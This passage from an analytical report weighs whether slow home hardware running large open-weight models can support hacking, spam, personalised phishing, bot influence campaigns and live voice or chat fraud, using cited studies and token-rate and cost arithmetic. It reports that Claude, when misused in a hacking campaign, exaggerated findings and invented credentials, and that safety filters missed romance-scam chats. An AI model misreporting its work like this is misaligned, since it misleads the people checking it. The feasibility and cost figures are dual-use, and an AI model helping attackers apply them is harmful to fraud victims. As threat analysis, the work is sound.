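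Slow hardware could not keep up with that request rate if the model had to write each request itself. Even at two requests per second and 50 tokens per request, the model would have to write 100 tokens per second, which would take about 240 machines running at 0.42 tokens per second each. But a single instruction can start an ordinary program that sends thousands of requests without further help from the model. The request rate measures the speed of the whole operation, and the model may have been writing much more slowly.

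The campaign also depended on attacking many organisations at once, which favours a data centre even when no single attack is urgent. Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or invented login details that did not work, so people had to check its results. Because the group used a hosted model, Anthropic was able to notice the campaign and close the accounts, which no provider could have done if the group had run a model on its own machines.

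Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers used agent software built for security testing, with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. One such program was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

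The NCSC found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks by people without such tools. The weaknesses they exploited were not new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future tools may be quieter.

Of the three advantages, slow hardware removes speed and probably low cost, since a full run with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs only $1.19 on a hosted service. Persistence remains, because a home machine can keep making attempts for months, but persistence against many targets takes a lot of computing.

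### Searching code offline

An offline search has no minimum speed, but a slow machine still has to do enough of it to succeed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that success rates rise by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubles. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling. On a slow machine, each doubling also doubles the wait, so the later gains take far longer than the early ones.

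About 8% of AISI's narrow tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens to complete. AISI also found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that take a person a minute use thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks use millions, and week-long tasks use billions. If a model writes 1.4% of the tokens in a billion-token task, it writes 14 million, which would take just over a year at 0.42 tokens per second.

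Patience can make up for unreliability. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that a model may have an ability but show it only occasionally, so the real obstacle is the cost of running it enough times. The average cost is:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

The same formula works for time. If each attempt takes a week and succeeds 5% of the time, repeated attempts produce one success every 20 weeks on average, which an offline searcher might accept. Repeating attempts works only if the chance of success is above zero and a program can check whether each supposed flaw is real.

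It is less clear that open-weight models have a useful chance of finding new flaws in important software. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which open-weight and closed models both scored near the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted. All nine leading models tested scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. One flaw isn't enough to show that models never find new ones, but together with Irregular's results for Kimi K3, the result suggests that models are much better at problems with a known answer than at original research.

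The best closed models have since improved. AISI says both Astra models did original research on Zero Energy, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools. It had not seen models do this in its earlier simulated networks. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027. Such a model might be at least as large as Kimi K3. If so, it would run at around a tenth of a token per second on an ordinary home machine, unless the software had also improved.

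For now, slow hardware probably limits offline search less than the models' own ability does.

### Defenders searching the same code

An attacker searching for flaws offline can work slowly, but this helps less if defenders are searching the same code with faster machines. If defenders find and fix the same flaw, the attacker can no longer use it on any computer that installs the fix, even after spending months finding it.

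Defenders have a large advantage in volume. Suppose a thorough search of one part of a program takes 1.4 million tokens, as many as a full Opus run on The Last Ones. At 35 tokens per second, a hosted model finishes in 11 hours. A defender could run a hundred of these searches at once, covering a hundred parts of the program for about $8,500. One machine generating 0.42 tokens per second would need more than ten years to complete all hundred searches.

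Defenders appear to be using this advantage. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. AISI's own teams spent two weeks using leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real problems.

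A slow searcher could still win occasionally, because attackers need only one flaw that works. If defenders have already found a share d of the flaws a searcher is able to find, and the searcher finds k of them, the chance that at least one is still secret is:

chance = 1 − dᵏ

If d is 90%, one discovery has a 10% chance of being new to the defenders, and ten independent discoveries have a 65% chance of including at least one that is. Attackers and defenders may use the same or similar models and find many of the same flaws, which would lower the attacker's chances. A slow machine could also take years to make ten discoveries, while defenders keep searching.

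Finding flaws quickly is only part of what matters, because a fix protects nobody until users install it. Publishing a fix may even help attackers at first, since it reveals that the flaw exists. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours. An attacker whose slow machine needs between a day and a week for a single 2.5-million-token attempt would usually be too late against an organisation that follows this advice, but would have plenty of time against one that takes a month to patch.

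Attackers may not need to find new flaws. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* judges that unskilled people may soon be able to break into many unpatched systems with an AI agent's help, if they can't already. That fits the NCSC's finding that attackers mostly exploit familiar weaknesses. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

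Defenders therefore have the greatest advantage where software has active maintainers and users who install fixes quickly. Speed matters little for old equipment whose manufacturer no longer issues fixes, because a flaw found after six months on a home computer is as useful to an attacker as one found in an afternoon. The NCSC advises replacing internet-facing systems that nobody can patch or monitor, or taking them offline, and assuming until then that someone may already have broken into them.

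## Spam, phishing and automated accounts

Spam, phishing and fake social media accounts rely on large numbers of short messages to people. Phishing messages try to trick the recipient into opening a link, giving away a password or sending money. Few of these messages need to be written quickly, because the recipient can't tell how long an unexpected email took to write. The obstacle for slow hardware is the amount of text to generate, which depends on whether the sender needs new text for every recipient.

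The sender's profit is:

profit = messages × response rate × gain per response − costs

A language model can raise the response rate by writing better messages and lower costs by replacing human writers. Neither change matters much if writing was already cheap or something else limits the number of messages.

### What spam earned before language models

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured the response rate to spam by infiltrating Storm, a network of infected computers that criminals used to send it. The researchers changed the links in some of the emails so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website. One campaign, which advertised an online pharmacy, sent almost 350 million emails over 26 days. In response, 28 people tried to buy something, or about one for every 12 million emails.

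Those purchases would have brought in $2,732, which is less than $8 per million emails. Spam services charged just under $80 per million for delivery at the time, so a pharmacy that paid that price would have lost money. The researchers suspect that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so avoided the fee. They saw only about 1.5% of the network and estimate that the whole campaign took in about $7,000 a day.

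Writing emails cost the spammers almost nothing. Storm's software filled a few templates from lists of subject lines and phrases, and the small differences between emails helped them get past filters. Using a language model instead would have been expensive. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), GPT-4 needed about 553 input tokens and 208 output tokens to write one phishing email. At the late-September price of OpenAI's small model Luna, a million emails of that size would cost about $160. The pharmacy's response rate would have had to rise twentyfold to cover that cost.

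Delivery was the bigger problem. About 81% of the Storm computers that reported deliveries appeared on a widely used blacklist of spam senders. Of those added only after they had started sending, half were added within an hour and a half. Better writing doesn't get an email past a blacklist, because the blacklist blocks the sender's address.

### When each reply costs money

Other frauds require a lot of work after the first email. In the best-known kind, a stranger promises the recipient a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains why the stories are so implausible. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence, and many of the people who reply would become suspicious before paying. A ridiculous story puts those people off at the start, which leaves the scammer with the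 most gullible.

Herley calls people viable if an attack on them would succeed. If an attack costs C and a success brings a net gain of G, attacking everyone is profitable only if:

share of viable people > C ÷ (G + C)

Suppose a scammer gains $2,000 from each victim and spends $20 worth of time on each correspondence. Answering everyone who replies pays only if at least 1% of them are viable. At Luna's price, a model that read 400,000 tokens and wrote 20,000 per correspondence would cost about five cents. The scammer could then profit even if only one person in 40,000 were viable. The scammer would also have less reason to deter sceptical people, so the first emails could become more believable.

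A scammer who can't afford to attack everyone has to guess who is viable, meaning who would fall for the scam. Herley gives an example in which a success gains nine times the cost of an attempt and the scammer can rank people fairly well by how likely they are to be viable. If 10% of the population is viable, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of those people. If only 1% is viable, it reaches about 34%, so a tenfold drop in viable people cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24. But if the cost of an attempt also falls tenfold, the most profitable strategy again reaches about 80% of viable people. Cheap inference can therefore make a fraud profitable even when few people would fall for it.

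Slow hardware limits how many correspondences a scammer can carry on rather than how many first emails they can send. A correspondence of 20,000 tokens takes about 13 hours to write at 0.42 tokens per second, so one machine could handle roughly 54 a month, or nearly 800 at 6 tokens per second. Victims would hardly notice the delay, since people expect to wait hours or days for a reply.

Even if generating text costs almost nothing, fraud still takes other work. Herley points out that criminals can steal bank passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage "mules", people who move the money for them. If a gang has only enough mules to empty ten accounts a week, using a model to find a thousand more victims doesn't increase its income.

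### One template or a message for each person

A phishing campaign that uses templates needs very little inference. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cites a count of 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025. Each attack can involve many emails, but they can share the same text. Writing a new 200-token template for every attack would have taken about 26 tokens per second in total, which is slower than a hosted model ordinarily generates text in a single conversation.

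In spear phishing, the attacker tailors each message to its recipient. A report by the security company Barracuda Networks attributed 66% of data breaches to spear phishing, although it made up only 0.1% of phishing emails. Barracuda sells protection against such emails, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures, but they fit the idea that a few tailored messages can do more damage than many generic ones. Writing the messages is the attacker's main work, because a person has to learn something about each target.

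Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could take over that work. They sent emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of its regular security training. Software collected public information about each target, and small open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters turned it into a profile and then an email. Everything ran on one Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics card.

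The comparison groups received emails that a researcher had written for each person, or the same general email as everyone else in their group.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, by small models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personal, by a researcher | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| General, by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| General, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report that 10.0% of all the model-written personal emails they sent drew a click, and conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates the effect. Only people with public information online could receive a personal email, while most of the general emails went to people without any, who clicked less often. Among people with public information, 32 of the 547 who received a general email clicked, or 5.9%. For this group, personalisation multiplied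 the click rate by about 1.8. Even this comparison is inexact, because the general emails were about a survey or a password, while the personal ones mostly offered things like conference invitations.

Having more information about a person did not help the models write better emails. Their emails had click rates of 12.7% and 12.1% among people with short and medium-length profiles, but only 6.3% among those with long ones. The emails based on long profiles used fewer of the specific details and were less closely tied to the person's interests. People with a large public presence may also be more careful, although they were not significantly less likely to click on the general emails.

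The employees knew from an earlier message that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more suspicious than usual. The researchers had also set the university's spam filter to let the emails through. In a separate test without that exemption, the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. It might have caught more if the sender had had a bad reputation. The researchers also note that the repeated sender names would have revealed the campaign to anyone who knew what to look for.

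The human writer, a senior security researcher, wrote much better emails but spent seven minutes on each, so 100 emails took nearly 12 hours. The models took about 45 seconds and cost roughly three cents per person. If the researcher's time cost $30 an hour, each click on a human-written email would cost about $14, compared with 29 cents for the models.

### When personal emails pay for themselves

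Three cents per email matters little to a fraudster but can make spam unprofitable. Among people with public information, personalisation produced about 4.5 extra clicks per hundred emails, so each extra click cost about 66 cents. The Storm pharmacy campaign drew about 10,500 visitors to its website and made an average of 26 cents in sales from each. A spammer selling pills would therefore have lost money on personalised emails, unless they also attracted visitors who were more likely to buy. If inference cost a third as much, the same emails would roughly break even.

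For other crimes, the price of each email hardly matters. In 2015, fraudsters posing as employees tricked the technology company Ubiquiti into transferring more than $46 million. At three cents each, that sum would pay for 1.5 billion personalised emails. The FBI put 2023 losses from this kind of fraud, known as business email compromise, at $2.9 billion.

A slow machine running a very large model would be a poor choice for the Braunschweig campaign. The software gave the models up to 20,000 tokens of web pages per person, which would take almost half an hour to read at 12 tokens per second. Writing a typical profile and a 200-token email would take another half hour at 0.42 tokens per second. At an hour per person, processing 4,010 people would take more than five months. The campaign took just over two days on the A40 because the models were small.

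An attacker with only twenty targets could wait for the large model, which would finish within a day and might write better emails. When Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles than the small models. The researcher's 24% click rate also leaves room for improvement, although with only 99 emails the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%.

### Simulated campaigns at RAND

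The Braunschweig test used a data-centre card. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) asked whether consumer hardware would be enough for entire campaigns. Puri based each simulated campaign on a real case and divided it into separate tasks that generated text, images or audio. One simulation followed the Ubiquiti fraud, and another followed a network of automated Twitter accounts that posted about Brexit. The others covered fake nude images and voice-cloning calls, which need a reply within a second or two.

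Puri ran small models on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and measured how much calculation and memory traffic each task required. The text models were Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, and the estimates extended to models of up to 30 billion parameters. The computing requirement for a campaign was then:

required computing speed = total work of all the tasks ÷ length of the campaign

The number of messages, their length, the size of the model and the duration were all uncertain, so Puri repeated the calculation many times, drawing a random value for each from a range. This gave a low and a high estimate for every campaign. Puri then multiplied the high estimates by ten to allow for work such as hidden reasoning or researching targets, and divided the low ones by ten to allow for more efficient software.

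A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle most of the estimated range for each campaign. Ten V100s would exceed even the highest estimates, and Puri notes that they cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

Puri's ranges also give the required rate in tokens per second. The lowest rate comes from sending the fewest and shortest messages over the longest campaign, and the highest from sending the most and longest messages over the shortest campaign.

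| Campaign | Messages | Tokens per message | Duration | Required rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails, lowest | 2,500 | 100 | 30 days | 0.1 tokens per second |
| Phishing emails, highest | 25,000 | 500 | 15 days | 9.6 tokens per second |
| Social media posts, lowest | 50,000 | 50 | 30 days | 1.0 tokens per second |
| Social media posts, highest | 100,000 | 100 | 15 days | 7.7 tokens per second |

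A machine writing 0.42 tokens per second could manage only the smaller email campaigns. The best slow machines, at around 6 tokens per second, could manage most of both ranges. A smaller model that fits in memory can easily reach even the highest rates. One example is the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that Sleeping Robots' workstation runs at 33.5 tokens per second. Puri's tenfold allowance for extra work raises the highest rates to 96 and 77 tokens per second, but a professional graphics card could still reach them with a compressed 27-billion-parameter model.

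The simulation is weaker evidence on whether such campaigns would succeed, because it assumed that the attacker already controlled the company email accounts used for the fraud. Gaining that control is probably harder than writing the emails. Puri also accepts that nobody has fully proved that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough. The Braunschweig results provide partial evidence for phishing, since even smaller models got one recipient in ten to click, but this doesn't show that they could get someone to transfer $46 million.

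Puri expects small models to improve quickly. On a public leaderboard of more than 5,000 open models, the model size needed to reach an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. However, the best model there scored only 52%, so the trend was measured on fairly weak models.

### Hundreds of millions of personal messages

Slow hardware is impractical for a spam campaign as large as the Storm pharmacy campaign if a model writes each email. At 200 tokens per email, 350 million emails come to 70 billion tokens. Writing them within 26 days takes about 31,000 tokens per second, which would require 5,200 machines at 6 tokens per second or 74,000 machines at 0.42.

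A single rack of Nvidia chips in a data centre would finish the job in two days, at Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 tokens per second. Generating the text would cost about $56,000 at Luna's price and the token counts in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*. Delivery would add about $28,000 at the 2008 price.

That estimate covers only the writing. Researching each person first, as in Braunschweig, would take about 7,000 A40 cards for the full 26 days, and at three cents per email it would cost more than $10 million. The fraud would need to bring in at least that much to be worthwhile. There is also little public information about most people on spam lists. Even for university employees, the Braunschweig researchers could link only about half of the email addresses to public data.

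Campaigns that are both very large and personal therefore need cheap, fast inference. But they would still face the limits that Storm faced. Hundreds of millions of emails have to be sent from many addresses, and mail providers block those addresses as soon as they notice them. Anyone using a hosted model would also have to send its provider 350 million similar requests without attracting attention.

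Attackers may prefer a smaller campaign. Someone who sent 10,000 personal emails at the Braunschweig rate would get about 1,000 clicks for $300. Getting 1,000 clicks from emails like the Storm pharmacy's would have taken about 33 million messages, most of them blocked or ignored.

### Whether larger models persuade better

A strong model on slow hardware would have an advantage over a small, fast one if its messages were much more persuasive. The evidence so far suggests that the difference is modest for short messages. Puri cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found "diminishing returns" from making models larger for single political messages. Models with only 7 billion parameters did better than a human comparison group and about as well as many larger models.

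Puri also cites a 2025 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than human persuaders did, even though the humans were offered a reward for succeeding. Puri says several open-weight models of 32 billion parameters or fewer have since overtaken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of 2024, on a popular ranking based on users' preferences. Users may prefer a model for reasons unrelated to persuasion, so the ranking only suggests that small models could now match Claude's result.

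The same models have also done well at phishing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) used agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o to research 101 volunteers, then sent them emails. They found that the agents had gathered accurate and useful information in 88% of cases. More than half of the people who received a fully automated email clicked the link, about the same as for emails by human experts. With some human help, 56% clicked.

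Those rates are about five times as high as the one in Braunschweig, but model size is probably only part of the reason. Heiding and colleagues had recruited people for a study, while the Braunschweig employees were at work and had received a warning. The earlier study also had small groups of about 25 people each. Click rates vary widely even without personalisation. Czybik and colleagues cite a test by Weinz and colleagues on 36,699 people, in which more than 30% of recipients in some organisations, especially small companies, clicked when sent generic AI-written emails.

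In a fair test, similar people would receive emails written by different models. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* compares five models on the same tasks and reports success rates of 94.3% for GPT-4 and 60.0% for Gemma-7B, a small open-weight model. But each model wrote only 105 messages, based on the profiles of three people, so the scores are weak evidence of how thousands of recipients would respond.

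Model size may matter more for the tasks that surround writing the message. The Braunschweig researchers found that small models often struggled to produce well-structured emails until they received extra training on examples from GPT-4o. The researchers also tested whether models could return one simple decision in a fixed format. A Gemma model with one billion parameters did so in 9% of cases, and a version with 12 billion did so in 99%. A Llama model with one billion parameters succeeded every time in the same test but made mistakes on the next hundred cases.

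A small, fast model is usually the better choice for bulk text. A large model is more useful for a few difficult targets, or for conversations in which the target asks questions that a weaker model would answer badly.

### Accounts that reply to people

Influence campaigns try to change what people believe, whereas spam and phishing campaigns aim for a click or a payment. Influence campaigns usually depend on fake accounts that look like ordinary people. Older automated accounts mostly repeated or forwarded fixed messages. A concern that became prominent in 2026 is that language models could run groups of accounts that answer people individually, coordinate with each other and change their approach when something doesn't work.

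Automated accounts would arguably be harder to detect and more effective if a language model ran them. Social networks can easily find identical posts, but a model can write every post differently and give each account its own interests and style. Several accounts could join the same discussion and appear to agree independently, which might make a rare opinion seem common. If the accounts tracked responses, they could drop arguments that failed and repeat the ones that worked.

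Conversations take more computing than prepared posts. If 13,000 accounts, as many as in the Brexit network, each wrote 20 replies a day at 75 tokens per reply, the model would have to generate about 226 tokens per second, compared with about 4 for posts on the scale of the Brexit campaign. It would also have to read the discussions, which at 1,000 tokens per reply adds about 3,000 tokens per second.

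On Luna, this would cost about $36 a day. On slow hardware, writing at 6 tokens per second would take 38 machines, and reading at 12 tokens per second would take 250 more. A single slow machine could run perhaps fifty such accounts, and it would spend most of the day reading. A small model on a few good graphics cards would be much more practical. Its replies would not have to be instant, because people on social networks often answer each other hours later.

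Accounts are likely to be scarcer than the text they post. A social network can ask new users for a phone number, limit how often they post, and look for groups of accounts that log in from the same place or act at the same times. None of these checks depends on how well the posts are written. Spammers also need an audience, and a new account with no followers may reach hardly anyone.

Learning from responses is also slow. If 1.0% of readers react to one version of an argument and 1.2% react to another, the campaign would need to show each version to about 43,000 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Generating more tokens doesn't help, because the limit is the number of readers. Reactions are also a poor measure of persuasion, since people often reply to a post because they disagree with it.

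### The dispute over the Brexit accounts

The Brexit network is a useful test of how much computing an influence campaign needs only if the campaign worked. Puri cites a 2019 study by Bastos and Mercea that described about 13,000 automated accounts, which posted roughly 65,000 tweets over two weeks around the 2016 referendum. Puri says the campaign is "thought to have influenced" a major political event and argues from it that even a modest number of posts can have serious effects.

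The evidence for that influence is weak. Puri cites a paper by Bruno and colleagues, but judging by its title, that paper is about automated accounts during a UK election. Describing what such accounts posted also doesn't show that anyone changed their vote. Researchers would need to know who saw the posts and how those people would have voted otherwise.

The network seems unlikely to have decided the referendum. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so the result would have been different if about 635,000 Leave voters had chosen Remain. To change that many minds, the network would have had to win over almost ten voters with each of its 65,000 tweets, on average. Most of the accounts were also not very active, averaging five tweets each.

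The network could plausibly have had an indirect effect. Automated accounts can push a story until real people and newspapers spread it further, and they can persuade supporters of one side to vote or opponents to stay at home. A campaign could also matter in a much closer contest. These possibilities make the effect harder to measure, and the number of posts is a poor measure of it.

The computing needed for a similar campaign is much easier to estimate. At 75 tokens each, 65,000 posts over two weeks require about 4 tokens per second, which the fastest of the slow machines can produce. If the original posts did change the result, a private computer could write enough text for another such campaign. If they had little effect, the same number of posts from a language model would help only if they were far more persuasive or reached many more people.

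## Live fraud by voice, video and chat

People on the phone notice every second of delay, unlike people reading an email. An automated caller therefore has to give each reply within seconds, and using more machines doesn't shorten the wait.

In research on ten languages, the most common gap between speakers was 0 to 200 milliseconds, according to *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026), which cites the research. Producing speech takes about 600 to 1,500 milliseconds, according to *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025), so listeners must start preparing an answer while the other person is still talking.

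Automated callers usually wait for the other person to finish a sentence before replying, and people tolerate some delay. Popoca Moran and colleagues cite a study in which delays beyond 4 seconds made conversations with AI characters worse. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) adds that people interrupt slow systems more often or lose interest. For a fraudster, a long silence can also reveal that the caller is a machine.

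### One turn of an automated call

Most automated callers use one program to convert the person's speech to text, a language model to write a reply, and another program to convert the reply to speech. Popoca Moran and colleagues timed two systems of this type, along with GPT-Live, an OpenAI model that handles speech directly. Each system negotiated freight prices in Spanish in 77 calls with a program that played recordings of one speaker. The median waits for a reply, measured from the listener's end, ranged from 2.4 to 3.1 seconds.

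In the faster of the two three-program systems, replies that needed no outside information began after 1.8 seconds. The language model took about 0.7 seconds of that to produce its first words. Speech recognition took 0.2 seconds but didn't add to the wait, because it ran while the software was detecting whether the speaker had finished. Detecting this, generating speech and transmitting the audio took up most of the remaining time. Calling another program, for example to check a price, added about a second.

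Developers' stated response times can be much shorter than the delay a listener experiences. OpenAI gives GPT-Live's response time as 0.8 seconds, but listeners in the test waited 2.4 seconds, mostly because the audio took time to pass through OpenAI's service. Hardware and software also make a large difference. In *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), one speech model answered in about 0.7 seconds through a cloud service and in about 146 seconds on a local machine with standard software.

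### How fast the model has to write

In Puri's simulation of voice-cloning fraud, each turn lasts 1 to 2 seconds and each reply has 10 to 30 tokens. Those ranges give the required rate for the text alone:

lowest rate = 10 tokens ÷ 2 seconds = 5 tokens per second

highest rate = 30 tokens ÷ 1 second = 30 tokens per second

If the other steps take half a second, the range rises to about 7 to 60 tokens per second. But a system can start speaking before the reply is complete. The model then only has to generate text at least as fast as the voice speaks it, about 3.3 tokens per second.

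A small model is fast enough for most of even the stricter range. Sleeping Robots' workstation runs a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model at 33.5 tokens per second, so a 30-token reply takes 0.9 seconds. The same machine runs GLM-5.2 at 0.42 tokens per second, so it needs 24 seconds to write 10 tokens and 71 seconds to write 30. It also has to process what the other person has just said, which could take another minute, judging by Li's MacBook Air.

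The fastest of the slow machines come closer, taking 1.7 seconds to write a 10-token reply at 6 tokens per second. But if the machine reads no faster than it writes, a 20-token question adds more than three seconds, pushing the total past the four-second mark. Even on an ordinary hosted model, a few hundred tokens of hidden reasoning would make the wait too long.

An AI model can answer quickly on very cheap hardware if it is small enough. In *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)*, Naeem, Ruma and colleagues (2026) built a voice assistant that runs entirely on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. It started to answer after 3.2 seconds, of which the language model took 1.8. That model has 1.1 billion parameters and wrote 12.3 tokens per second, while one with 3.8 billion wrote only 2.8. The assistant's limited reasoning would probably make it bad at fraud, and its speech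 tests used only short commands.

A machine that is fast enough for one call can usually handle several. At 100 tokens per second, a 20-token reply takes a fifth of a second to generate, and each call may need a reply only every ten or fifteen seconds.

Phrases such as "let me check" can hide part of a delay. GPT-Live used them, and its first sound came about half a second sooner than that of the faster three-program system, but there was no clear difference in when the actual answers began. Such phrases can cover a delay of a few seconds, but not one of a minute.

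Automated callers also make mistakes that a faster model wouldn't fix. The two systems built from three programs misheard about 13% of spoken amounts, mainly because the speech recogniser left out words before the language model received the text. In a separate test with interruptions, the systems recorded 25 agreements, 12 of which the other person had not accepted. Sometimes the system treated an "ok" as consent when the person had said it while the system was still mid-sentence.

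### Recordings, live calls and long chats

How long a reply can take varies widely between forms of fraud. The table compares the time needed to write one message, excluding any reading or reasoning. The right-hand column is for the Qwen model on Sleeping Robots' workstation.

| Form | Tolerable wait | Tokens per message | At 0.42 tokens per second | At 6 | At 33.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded voicemail | Hours or days | 100 | 4 minutes | 17 seconds | 3 seconds |
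| Live call | 1 to 4 seconds | 10–30 | 24–71 seconds | 1.7–5 seconds | 0.3–0.9 seconds |
| Text chat over weeks | Minutes or hours | 13–40 | 31–95 seconds | 2–7 seconds | 0.4–1.2 seconds |

Fraud with recordings works even on slow hardware, because the fraudster finishes the recording before anyone hears it. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, voters received automated calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting (*The Voiceprint Fallacy*, 2026). Puri describes voicemails in which a clone of someone's voice asks their relatives or friends for money. But a recording can't answer questions, and anyone who calls back on that person's usual number will reach them.

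Live video needs fast image processing, because at 25 frames per second, face-swapping software has 40 milliseconds for each frame. If a person does the talking, the scam doesn't need a language model. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 34 insiders from scam operations about their use of AI from late 2024 onwards. At least three-quarters described AI-made faces or voices, for example in brief video calls meant to prove that an invented person was real. The fakes aren't always convincing. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) mentions online job interviews in which the applicant's lips did not match the voice.

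### Whether people believe the caller

Cloned voices are good enough to fool many listeners. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Barrington and colleagues, which cloned more than 200 people's voices with a commercial system. Listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They could tell whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Puri cites a similar detection rate for recordings made with speech models of fewer than 10 million parameters, so convincing speech may need very little computing power.

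Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, found even lower accuracy with scam calls. They played 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds to 22 people, who correctly identified the voice as human or AI only 37.5% of the time. This doesn't mean that people generally do worse than chance, because the eight human clips came from just two speakers reading a script, and most listeners took five of the eight for AI. The AI voices were generic, so the test can't show whether people would detect an imitation of a relative.

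People in these tests knew that some voices might be artificial. Someone who gets a call that sounds like a frightened relative may not think to check, and a phone line removes some of the detail that could reveal a cloned voice.

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested complete calls by having an automated caller phone 240 people who were playing employees of an invented company. Overall, 52% gave away information they were supposed to protect. The share was 77% among those who received no warning and 33% among those who received the strongest warning. About 68% found the conversation realistic.

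The participants had no real money or secrets to lose, which may have made them less careful. The four groups differed only in the warnings they received, so the experiment doesn't show whether a human caller would have done better. The AI caller used GPT-4 Turbo, which is probably weaker than some models that now run fast on a single graphics card.

### Romance and investment scams by text

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds an emotional relationship with the victim over weeks of messages and then recommends a fake investment. Criminal groups run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are victims of human trafficking. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and chatted with them, and senior staff then took over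 to get the money.

All 34 insiders in the later interviews said ChatGPT was part of daily work. Staff used it to translate messages, improve their style and draft replies. None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could build trust on its own. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About 46% did so for the AI agent and 18% for the human. The volunteers also said they trusted the agent more, and they sent it most of their messages.

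Those percentages correspond to about ten people and about four people. The AI and human partners recommended different apps for different reasons, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training rather than experienced scammers. Ten other volunteers dropped out before the end. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger. Still, the trial gives no sign that people trust an AI partner less than a human one when they don't know which is which.

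Speed was no advantage in the trial, because instant answers would have looked suspicious. The agent deliberately waited minutes before replying. Its messages were 10 to 30 words, or about 13 to 40 tokens. GLM-5.2 could write one in at most about a minute and a half on Sleeping Robots' workstation, and might take another minute to process the latest message.

If each reply took three minutes and each victim received 50 replies a day, one slow machine could keep up with nine or ten victims. A human worker in a scam compound handles dozens. Even 300 tokens of reasoning before a reply would add 12 minutes. A victim might accept that delay now and then, but reasoning before every reply would leave the machine time for only one or two victims.

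Scammers also have little reason to use such a machine. A model that fits on one graphics card now scores about as well on general tests as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and hosted models haven't been hard to misuse. The three safety filters that Gressel and colleagues tested flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, since each message looks like ordinary friendliness. Insiders said managers banned Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, but most of the 34 insiders reached ChatGPT through software that hides a user's location.

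### Reported losses and AI's share

The FBI received just over a million complaints about internet crime in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. About 22,000 of those complaints mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million.

| Type of fraud | All losses, $ million | AI-related, $ million | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 8,649 | 632 | 7.3% |
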